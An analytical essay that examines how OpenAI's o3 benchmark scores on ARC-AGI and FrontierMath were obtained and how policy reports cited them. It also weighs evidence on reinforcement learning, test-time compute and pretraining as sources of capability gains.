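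ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle. On any of these estimates, the 1,024-attempt run cost at least several hundred times as much per puzzle, and the cheaper run cost four to forty times as much. At the March price, the cheaper run would have exceeded the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, where its 75.7% score had taken first place.

OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, which by Mitchell's count means 300 of the 400 puzzles. ARC Prize later described this as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", but the earlier, narrower description is probably accurate. Training on these puzzles was legitimate, because they are meant for that purpose and do not include the 100 test puzzles. However, it makes the comparison with earlier models uneven, because OpenAI had not tuned o1 for the test in this way. ARC Prize wrote in December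 that it had not yet tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

### The o3 that the public received

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the earlier o3. It could take in images, had been tuned for chat and other products, and had less test-time compute available. OpenAI also had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some, since they are widely available online.

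ARC Prize tested the released model on ARC-AGI-1 and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format that it had launched in March. At least two members of the public had solved every puzzle in the new set. These are the results for all versions of o3, including o3-pro, a more expensive variant:

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | – | $26 (latest estimate) |
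| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | – | $4,560 (latest estimate) |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% | – |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.50 |
| o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | 4.9% | $4.16 |

The high-effort scores came later than the others. In April 2025, o3 at high effort returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using that score because o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, has the complete results.

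OpenAI made all the changes at once, so nobody can say which of them accounts for the drop from 75.7% to 60.8%. Even so, the released o3 scored nearly twice o1's best result of 32%, without direct training on the puzzles and at a cost of 50 cents per puzzle. A government adviser needed these figures to judge what o3 could do for an ordinary customer, but they did not exist in January 2025, when Bengio's note came out.

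### The same gap on FrontierMath

Bengio's note also charted o3's score on FrontierMath, a set of new, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled and kept unpublished. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them, according to Fortune (2025), and o3 solved just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration.

Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April and measured about 10%. Mark Chen of OpenAI had attributed the higher December figure to aggressive test-time compute settings, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that roughly matches Epoch's. Epoch offered further explanations, including that OpenAI may have used better software around the model and that the two tests used different versions of the problem set, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse reproduces a ranking that places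 the released o3 third, behind two smaller OpenAI models, with o4-mini first at 15% to 19%.

OpenAI had a closer relationship with FrontierMath than with ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. Epoch conceded that it had not made the arrangement clear enough to the mathematicians who contributed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred the company from training on them, and Epoch held back a separate set for independent tests.

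None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch's own measurement of 10% is also at least five times what earlier models scored. But OpenAI's reported score on FrontierMath, like its score on ARC-AGI-1, came from a model the public never received, running with more compute than customers would get.

### Chollet, Mitchell and Ord on the December score

Language models had done poorly on Chollet's test for five years, and he was the most impressed by o3's result. He called it "a genuine breakthrough" and argued that GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of extra compute. In his view, older models store an enormous number of small procedures and retrieve whichever fits the question, so they fail on ARC puzzles, which require combining procedures in a new way. He thought o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of thought, using another model to rate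 how promising each was.

Chollet said his theory that o3 uses search was a guess, and it may well be wrong. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought o3 could be a single language model generating text in the ordinary way. This is closer to what OpenAI's researchers have said about the o-series. But Chollet's case for a breakthrough depends only on o3's scores and the fact that years of larger GPT models had barely raised scores on the benchmark.

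Even Chollet did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. At the highest compute setting, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles, although people find those straightforward. He also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

Mitchell called the performance "quite amazing" but thought it went against much of what had made the test interesting. Solvers were supposed to use little or no practice and little computation, but o3-preview had 300 practice puzzles and up to 1,024 attempts. She raised the same objection to the specialized programs that won the 2024 competition.

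Her larger doubt was whether o3 had learned the concepts behind the puzzles. She recalled a neural network that became very good at the video game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned which moves to make for which patterns of pixels, without learning general concepts such as "paddle" or "ball". To find out whether o3 was similarly brittle, she wanted it tested on variations of each puzzle and on the same concepts in other settings. She also wanted a test set of more than 100 puzzles.

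Ord's objection concerned the speed of progress. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he pointed out that ARC Prize's chart had no o1 and o3 results at the same cost. Even the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and the expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. The chart's logarithmic cost axis made these gaps look small.

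Ord then estimated how long the 1,024-attempt result would take to become affordable. He put its cost at $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person, so the cost had to fall a thousandfold. Epoch AI's figures implied that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that compute became 1.4 times cheaper. Together these reduce the cost about fourfold a year, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. Ord concluded that OpenAI had shown early what would be affordable in 2030, and that people who read the result as three months of progress would overestimate the pace.

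Ord was right that the December chart could not show whether the improvement came from a better model or a bigger budget. His calculation is weaker, because it assumes that a new technique gets cheaper at the average historical rate, when the early improvements are often the easiest. The released o3 suggests that this objection is right. It scored 60.8%, much better than o1, at 50 cents a puzzle, a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people, so heavy spending cannot explain the improvement. But it did not reach 87.5%, so it does not show whether his forecast was right.

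### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026

In mid-2025 the sceptics had a strong argument because every leading reasoning model scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that ordinary people could solve. ARC Prize concluded that these models shared limitations and that AGI would require new ideas.

That gap has since closed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, including 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

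ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. No leading model reached 1% at the launch, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that, with the second kind of software, the model needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the other. Anthropic's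 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard software, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

These results refute the idea that poor scores on ARC-AGI-2 revealed a lasting limit of reasoning models. They also weaken Mitchell's worry as it applies to the whole line of models, because training that taught only the quirks of ARC-AGI-1 would probably not produce models that do well at unfamiliar games. It remains unknown whether o3-preview itself had grasped the concepts, since the later models had far more training. The objections to the December 2024 score still stand because they concern how OpenAI obtained it.

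Scores also still depend on test conditions. Astra's two September scores differ by 37 points because the same model was run with different software around it. A month earlier, OpenAI had complained that ARC Prize's setup understated the performance of another of its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that developers may use general-purpose settings open to all customers but nothing custom-made for the test. ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the real world often has neither.

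### What Bengio told governments

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI policy has to an official scientific assessment. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The report came out shortly before a summit of governments in Paris, and it makes no policy recommendations. The chair wrote the note on o3 himself, partly in the first person.

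Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, began the note by reporting that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On some of these tests, it beat many, but not all, human experts. He called the ARC-AGI result a breakthrough and drew three kinds of conclusion from the scores.

He wrote that the pace of AI progress "may remain high or even accelerate" because more test-time compute seemed to overcome earlier limitations, giving developers a new way to make advances. He acknowledged that this generally makes models more expensive to use, but pointed to R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. He also thought the results made it more important to understand how far AI could speed up AI research.

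He was more tentative about risk. He wrote that earlier gains in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, and that further gains might do the same. He listed jobs, loss of control over AI systems and energy use as other areas that o3 might affect, and said its abilities could also help defenders. He advised readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts finished the report.

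o3 illustrated a recurring problem in the report, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". Governments may adopt measures that turn out to be useless if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait and capabilities advance suddenly. Bengio did not say which error was worse, but he asked researchers to urgently prioritize evidence on the safety and security implications in the coming weeks and months.

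This is more careful than his September argument that o1 made SB 1047 urgent. He wrote that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks, and that the evidence could neither establish nor rule out serious new dangers. According to the caption of his chart, o3 and some other recent models had benefited from more test-time compute and better scaffolding (the software around a model).

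Bengio did not mention that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles, that the higher score took 1,024 attempts per puzzle, or that each puzzle had cost far more than a person would charge. ARC Prize had disclosed the training, the number of attempts and the cost of the cheaper run on the day of the announcement, and Bengio's chart cites Chollet's post. His omission of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath is more excusable, because the press began covering it only in January.

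The missing details matter most for conclusions about the pace of progress. A reader who sees a line on a chart rise steeply between September and December will naturally extend it, but part of that rise came from a larger computing budget and from training on ARC puzzles. That training also bears on whether the score measured abstract reasoning in general or skill at this type of puzzle.

Whether o3's high-cost score is a good guide to risk depends on who is using the model. A government planning a cyberattack could easily pay $4,560 for one answer that worked, so the score is a fair guide to the worst case. A petty criminal or an employer deciding whether to replace a clerk could not. Bengio put all of these risks in the same paragraph, and a sentence about cost would have helped his readers tell them apart.

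Even so, later ARC scores have supported his main inference, that progress might stay fast or accelerate. His chart also showed other results, including those from a mathematics exam and a test of real software problems, so a reader who disregarded the ARC-AGI score would still have had reason to think that o3 was a substantial advance.

In a joint foreword to the report, ministers Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom and Clara Chappaz of France wrote that AI capabilities had continued to grow, but they did not name o3 or any other model.

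### The claim in later editions

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues published an interim update, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, which kept the central point of the Chair's note but dropped its example. They credited recent advances mainly to reinforcement learning on hard problems and greater test-time compute, and less to larger models. Their main text mentions neither o3 nor ARC-AGI.

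By then, the case for rapid progress had better evidence behind it and no longer depended on a demonstration by one company. Models from more than one company had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the best score had risen from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains thousands of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, it had risen from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26%.

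The update is also much more explicit than the Chair's note about how benchmark scores can mislead. The January note described o3's real-world abilities as unknown, but didn't mention how often strong test scores fail to carry over to real-world work. In the update, Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis in which models' output matched the text of SWE-bench problems word for word by up to 35%, compared with at most 18% for similar tasks elsewhere, which suggests that the models had memorized some of the problems. In another study, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. In a simulated software company, the best AI agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks.

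The update partly answers the question about risk that Bengio had left open. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released models with extra safeguards because the models might contribute to biological or other weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had not established this danger but could not rule it out. Nine months after the Chair's note, companies were acting on incomplete evidence, much as he had said policymakers would have to.

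The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. Its main chart of test scores still includes FrontierMath but leaves out ARC-AGI, and it uses o1 to illustrate what reasoning models can do. The forewords, this time by ministers from Britain and India, again do not mention o3.

Bengio and colleagues make two points relevant to the capability-surprise argument. The first is that particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. In their example, which predates o3, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They note that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The second point is that a reasoning model's effective capabilities can grow after its developer has finished it, if users give it more compute. o3-preview's rise from 75.7%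 to 87.5% is a clear case, although they do not cite it. For a regulator, this means that a test at one level of compute may understate what the same model can do at another.

### The California report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published on 17 June 2025, relies heavily on the International AI Safety Report. It quotes that report's description of the evidence dilemma at length, including the phrase "sudden leaps in AI capabilities". Bommasani had helped write the international report, and Bengio reviewed a draft of the Californian one.

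Bommasani and colleagues open their section on what had changed since the veto by stating that capabilities had "rapidly improved". They attribute much of this improvement to test-time compute and cite the benchmark results of o1, o3 and R1. For o3, they cite two other achievements instead of the ARC-AGI score, and both claims need some correction.

They write that OpenAI entered o3 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it reached gold-medal level without any test-time strategy designed by people. o3 did reach that level, but OpenAI entered a tuned version of o1 in the contest and ran o3 on the same problems afterwards.

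The California report also states that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists". The October update describes the finding more narrowly, saying that models could troubleshoot virology laboratory protocols better than 94% of the experts who took the test. That is alarming, since troubleshooting is where a beginner would need help. But the test measures answers to written questions about one part of a virologist's work, and the California report's sentence reads as if o3 were better at virology as a whole.

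They also write, oddly, that R1 shows how test-time compute has made AI more cost-efficient, because building a model of a given quality now takes less compute. Building a model can take less compute if longer reasoning makes up for a smaller training run, but using the model then costs more, as Bengio had warned. o3-preview was an extreme example.

The stronger part of their case comes from the developers' own risk assessments. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain this ability soon. Anthropic had given a similar warning about its next model in February and then added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered an early warning for cyberattacks. These statements address danger directly, so readers don't have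 to infer it from an ARC-AGI score. The companies also have a commercial reason to avoid overstating the danger of their products, although a reputation for powerful models is also commercially valuable.

Because the evidence was incomplete, Bommasani and colleagues favored policies that would produce more of it: public disclosure by developers, access for outside testers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A separate chapter advises on how to choose thresholds. They did not recommend reviving California's SB 1047 or take a position on any other bill. Of their recommendations, o3's history best supports outside testing. ARC Prize and Epoch AI established how far the released model fell short of the December scores, and they could do so because OpenAI gave or sold them access.

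In the same month, ARC Prize used o3 to criticize SB 1047. It wrote that o3-preview had ended the period in which AI advanced through pretraining alone, and that the bill was based on the belief that larger pretraining runs posed an imminent danger. That description of the bill is only partly right. SB 1047 did use training compute to determine which models it covered, and its sponsors did expect larger models to be more dangerous. But its safety duties concerned the harm a covered model could cause, and would have applied whether the model's abilities came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

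## Whether capability rose without larger pretraining

ARC Prize's view that o3-preview had ended the era of pretraining was common in the policy debate. People who held it tended to conflate the weak claim that pretraining had not grown, the strong claim that total training compute had hardly grown, and the claim that the models needed no more compute of any kind, even to answer questions.

There is now good evidence that pretraining stayed about the same size, though that evidence took two years to appear. Total training compute probably rose a little for o1 and by an unknown amount for o3. The claim that capability rose without more compute of any kind is false, since OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed accuracy rising with the compute spent on each answer.

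### OpenAI's pretraining figures

For a long time, outsiders had to guess which pretrained model o1 was built on. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, with a lineage that the company keeps secret. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls GPT-4o only the "likely predecessor" of o1.

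In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released much better evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before RL begins, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that testers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.904 means that the model gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 40% on a geometric average, and a loss of 0.876 means about 42%.

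Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared these losses with a capability index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

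GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, and the simplest explanation is that OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. o3's loss is 0.002 lower than o1's. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's 2026 analysis for METR, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. At that rate, the difference between o1 and o3 is about a month of progress. The capability index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by another 6.5 from o1 to o3, so nearly all of the improvement must have come after pretraining.

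Equal loss does not strictly prove equal compute, because OpenAI could have reached the same loss with a larger or smaller run. OpenAI also took the test text from its own codebase, so the measurements show how well the models predict code, not text in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports a related concern that the published figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into fragments. That would distort comparisons of GPT-4 with later models, but it matters much less for comparing GPT-4o with o1, since both came after the change.

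Anthropic's own models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. The largest rise came with 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model. (Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so 0.279 does not make Claude better at prediction than GPT-4o.)

### DeepSeek-R1 as an experiment

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published much of what OpenAI had withheld. R1's benchmark scores were very similar to o1's, and DeepSeek named the pretrained model it started from, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Anyone can therefore compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same pretraining in both cases.

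R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, gives the cleanest comparison. DeepSeek applied RL directly to the pretrained model, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

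R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the longer training process DeepSeek used for R1. The company first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran RL. Next it had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned the model on them along with non-reasoning material, such as writing tasks. A second round of RL trained the model to be helpful and harmless and to reason better.

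R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot built on the same pretrained model, scored 39.2%. This is probably a fairer comparison for policy purposes than R1-Zero's rise from 15.6%, which was the score of a raw pretrained model that had never learned to answer questions as an assistant does. Some of R1-Zero's early gains may have come from learning to present an answer properly. R1 scored about twice as high as the chatbot, whereas R1-Zero's score rose about fivefold. Both gains were large and came without any change to pretraining.

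The comparison does not hold test-time compute fixed. R1-Zero's chains of thought grew much longer during RL, so the trained model used far more computation on each problem. DeepSeek's results show that a company can make a model much better at mathematics without more pretraining, but they don't show how much of the gain would remain if the model were limited to short chains of thought.

DeepSeek also disclosed its training costs. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. This took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, about 5.5% of the pretraining cost.

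Before DeepSeek published that figure, Epoch AI had estimated from the January preprint that the RL stage generated about 2 trillion fragments of text, took 6 × 10^23 operations, and cost about $1 million. That would be about 20% of pretraining. DeepSeek has the records, so its figure deserves more weight, but a figure for training a finished model usually leaves out failed runs and side experiments. Epoch warns that such research could cost far more than the main RL run if a developer has to try many problem sets and scoring methods in parallel.

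R1 took between 5% and 20% more training compute than V3. That is a small increase compared with the growth in training compute for the largest models, which is about fourfold a year according to Epoch's figures.

### What a logarithmic scale means for cost

On the logarithmic axes of OpenAI's two o1 charts, a straight line looks like steady progress, while the cost of each step keeps growing.

A hypothetical model might score 50% on a test at $1 per question and gain ten points each time its compute grows tenfold. It would reach 60% at $10, 70% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. These steps look identical on the chart, but the first adds $9 per question and the last adds $900.

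o1's figures are of this kind. Generating 64 answers to each AIME problem, instead of one, raised its score by about nine points. Going from 1 to 64 takes six doublings, so each doubling of compute bought about 1.5 points. That is very close to the 1.6 points per doubling that o3-preview later gained on ARC-AGI-1.

Scaling up the RL stage was inexpensive in 2024 because developers were starting from so little. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending only a small amount on RL, that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to scale RL up to "hundreds of millions and billions". A tenfold increase from $100,000 costs a developer $900,000, a small sum for a frontier company, while a tenfold increase from $100 million costs $900 million. The low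 price of o1's improvement was thus partly a matter of timing, and legislators would have been wrong to treat it as a permanent property of reasoning models.

OpenAI wrote in the o1 announcement that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", and that it was still investigating them. One possible constraint, according to Epoch, is that developers may struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems with answers they can check. It is also uncertain how well training on mathematics and programming carries over to fields where answers cannot be checked automatically.

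The shape of o1's curves shows less about the method than many readers assumed. In his essay for Forethought on charts of this type, Ord pointed out that brute force, such as generating many answers and picking one, also produces a straight line on a logarithmic axis. He guessed that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but OpenAI's charts provide little evidence of this. He also showed that over a wide enough range these lines bend into an S, flattening at both ends, so a straight stretch in the middle gives little indication of where the curve will level off.

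According to Epoch, o1's curves and those in DeepSeek's paper look fairly similar to the scaling laws for pretraining, at least for mathematics and coding. If that holds, reinforcement learning is another way to turn compute into capability, at its own rate, and developers will want to put more and more compute into it.

### RL's share of training compute

OpenAI has never published the size of its RL stages, so the estimates come mostly from other companies' models:

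| Model | Compute for RL | Compared with pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20%, or 5–6% by DeepSeek's own cost figure |
| o1 | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| o3 | about ten times o1's | undisclosed |

The figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are a poor guide to o1. Both companies first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models (o3-mini for Microsoft, R1 for Nvidia). Their own RL stages could be short because OpenAI and DeepSeek had already done much of the necessary training, and the table leaves out the compute they used for it.

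R1 is a better guide because it was an early reasoning model at roughly o1's level. But Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably the larger model, so each fragment of text in its RL stage would have taken more compute. However, OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have trained more efficiently. In mid-2025, The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put typical RL stages at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, compared with more than 10^26 for all the training of Grok 3, a large model from Elon Musk's xAI.

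The uncertainty is greater for o3. If o1's RL stage took about as much compute as Epoch's estimate for R1, then o3's took about 6 × 10^24 operations, twice what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. OpenAI probably used more compute for pretraining than DeepSeek did, so RL may still have been a modest share of o3's total. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that total was slightly or substantially above o1's.

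Ord finds that the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is about what he would expect from another tenfold increase in RL. Under the same starting assumption, GPT-5's RL stage would have used 6 × 10^25 operations. This estimate is weak because it builds one guess on another, but it shows how quickly a stage that grows tenfold at a time stops being negligible.

RL compute has to stop growing at that pace soon. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full o1, and Epoch calculated in 2025 that a few more tenfold increases, each four months apart, would bring RL compute up to that of the world's largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

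A worked example shows how this affects the total. The numbers are invented, and the developer and its models are hypothetical.

- **The first model.** The developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, and RL makes up 15% of the total. Pretraining is the other 85%, so the total is 3 × 10^25 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5 × 10^25. RL accounts for about 5.3 × 10^24 of it. The total is roughly a third of 10^26.
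- **The second model.** The developer reuses the same pretrained model and spends twenty times as much on RL, which comes to about 1.06 × 10^26 operations. Together with pretraining, the total is about 1.36 × 10^26, and RL now makes up 78% of it.

Total training compute has nearly quadrupled with no growth in pretraining. It passes 10^26 FLOP once RL compute has grown about thirteenfold, which takes less than five months at the pace from o1 to o3 and almost two years at fourfold a year. The claim that capability rose with hardly any extra training compute would be accurate for the first model but badly wrong for the second.

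### Compute spent on users and compute spent in training

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord separates the test-time compute a model uses to serve customers from the test-time compute a developer uses during training. This distinction makes the claim about "no more compute" easier to judge. The model generates text in both cases, so the computation is the same, but different people pay for it and its effects on the world are different.

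When the extra compute goes into serving customers, someone has to pay for it again with every answer. Customers can choose how much to buy, so they might spend a thousand times the usual amount on a deep mathematics problem and nothing extra on a simple question. Richer customers can get better answers. A company with a fixed stock of chips can also run fewer copies of its model. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, it can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, so a new model would have a smaller immediate effect on the world.

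When the extra compute goes into training, the developer uses it once and every later answer benefits. A developer might have a reasoning model work for a long time on mathematics and programming problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and add them to the next model's pretraining data. This would help if companies were running short of good text, as some reports suggested in 2024.

Ord also describes a more powerful version of the idea, which DeepMind used in its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind began with a network that made quick judgements about moves. It amplified the network by having it search through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and had two copies play 25,000 games this way. It then trained the network to reach the same conclusions without the search. DeepMind repeated this process many times, starting each time with the improved network.

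A language-model developer who could do the same would repeatedly turn slow, compute-heavy deliberation into fast intuition. The rules of Go settle who has won, but most human work has no such clear test. Mathematics and programming come closest. For essays, Ord suggests several rounds of editing and then a check for originality and errors, which depends much more on the checker's judgement.

Ord classed o1 and R1 as models that use their extra compute when answering users, but mentioned suggestions that OpenAI had trained o3 on many runs of o1, which would count as training compute. In practice, reinforcement learning adds to both kinds of compute. Epoch's figure of 2 trillion tokens for R1 refers to text the model generated during training. That training also made R1 produce long outputs, which its users pay for.

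Ord's rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of scaling was that each tenfold increase in test-time compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given ten thousand times the usual test-time compute performs like one trained with 10^27. (The rule gives about 6 × 10^26, which he rounded up.) He took the rule from research that predates o1, where results ranged from 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, so the equivalent increase in pretraining might be anywhere from threefold to tenfold. He also warned that many techniques for using extra test-time compute stop helping after a while, and that a model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

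Ord's later work is less encouraging about the prospects for RL. He compared OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 and found that o3, with ten times as much RL training, performed about as well as o1 would if it wrote three times as much text for each answer. He found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of software engineering and science. If that pattern holds, matching a tenfold increase in test-time compute requires a hundredfold increase in RL training.

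Together, the two rules imply that ten times the RL compute improves a model roughly as much as three times the test-time compute, or slightly more than twice the pretraining compute. When the RL stage cost a million dollars and pretraining cost tens of millions, scaling RL tenfold was much cheaper than doubling pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, it is a bad deal, because the developer has to raise RL spending to ten times the pretraining budget for about the same gain as doubling that budget.

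Some of Ord's evidence is thin. He read his exchange rates off a few published charts, and he notes that he could not check other companies because they keep their training curves confidential. The results are also specific to tests with checkable answers. But his finding fits what Amodei wrote about the early part of the curve, and it explains how RL could produce a dramatic improvement in 2024 without implying that similar improvements would follow every few months.

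Ord also concludes that RL helped the first reasoning models mostly by enabling them to make good use of long chains of thought. If so, OpenAI had found a way to make more compute useful, which is nearly the opposite of the gain without more compute that some people described. It had also moved much of the cost from its own training budget to the price of each answer.

### GPT-4.5 and the recovery of pretraining

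OpenAI did try larger pretraining with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It was the largest model the company had trained by then, and it had no reasoning training. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". According to *On GPT-4.5*, OpenAI rated its cybersecurity and autonomy risks low, compared with medium ratings for its reasoning models.

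GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run still produced a better model. According to figures OpenAI published in 2026, its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year's progress at the usual rate. It also scored ten points higher on Anthropic's index. These results do not support the conclusion that pretraining had stopped working, which many people drew when GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm reports from late 2024. In those reports, unnamed employees of leading companies said that scaling pretraining well beyond GPT-4 had brought only modest gains.

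Larger pretraining raised capability less than RL did, however. If one step in pretraining adds ten points, as GPT-4.5's did, o1's gain over GPT-4o equals about one and a half such steps, and o3's slightly more than two. This comparison is crude because ten points at one level of the index may not mean the same as ten points at another, OpenAI also changed its post-training between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the reasoning models used more compute for each answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, uses the same comparison to argue against Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but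 not an upper bound".

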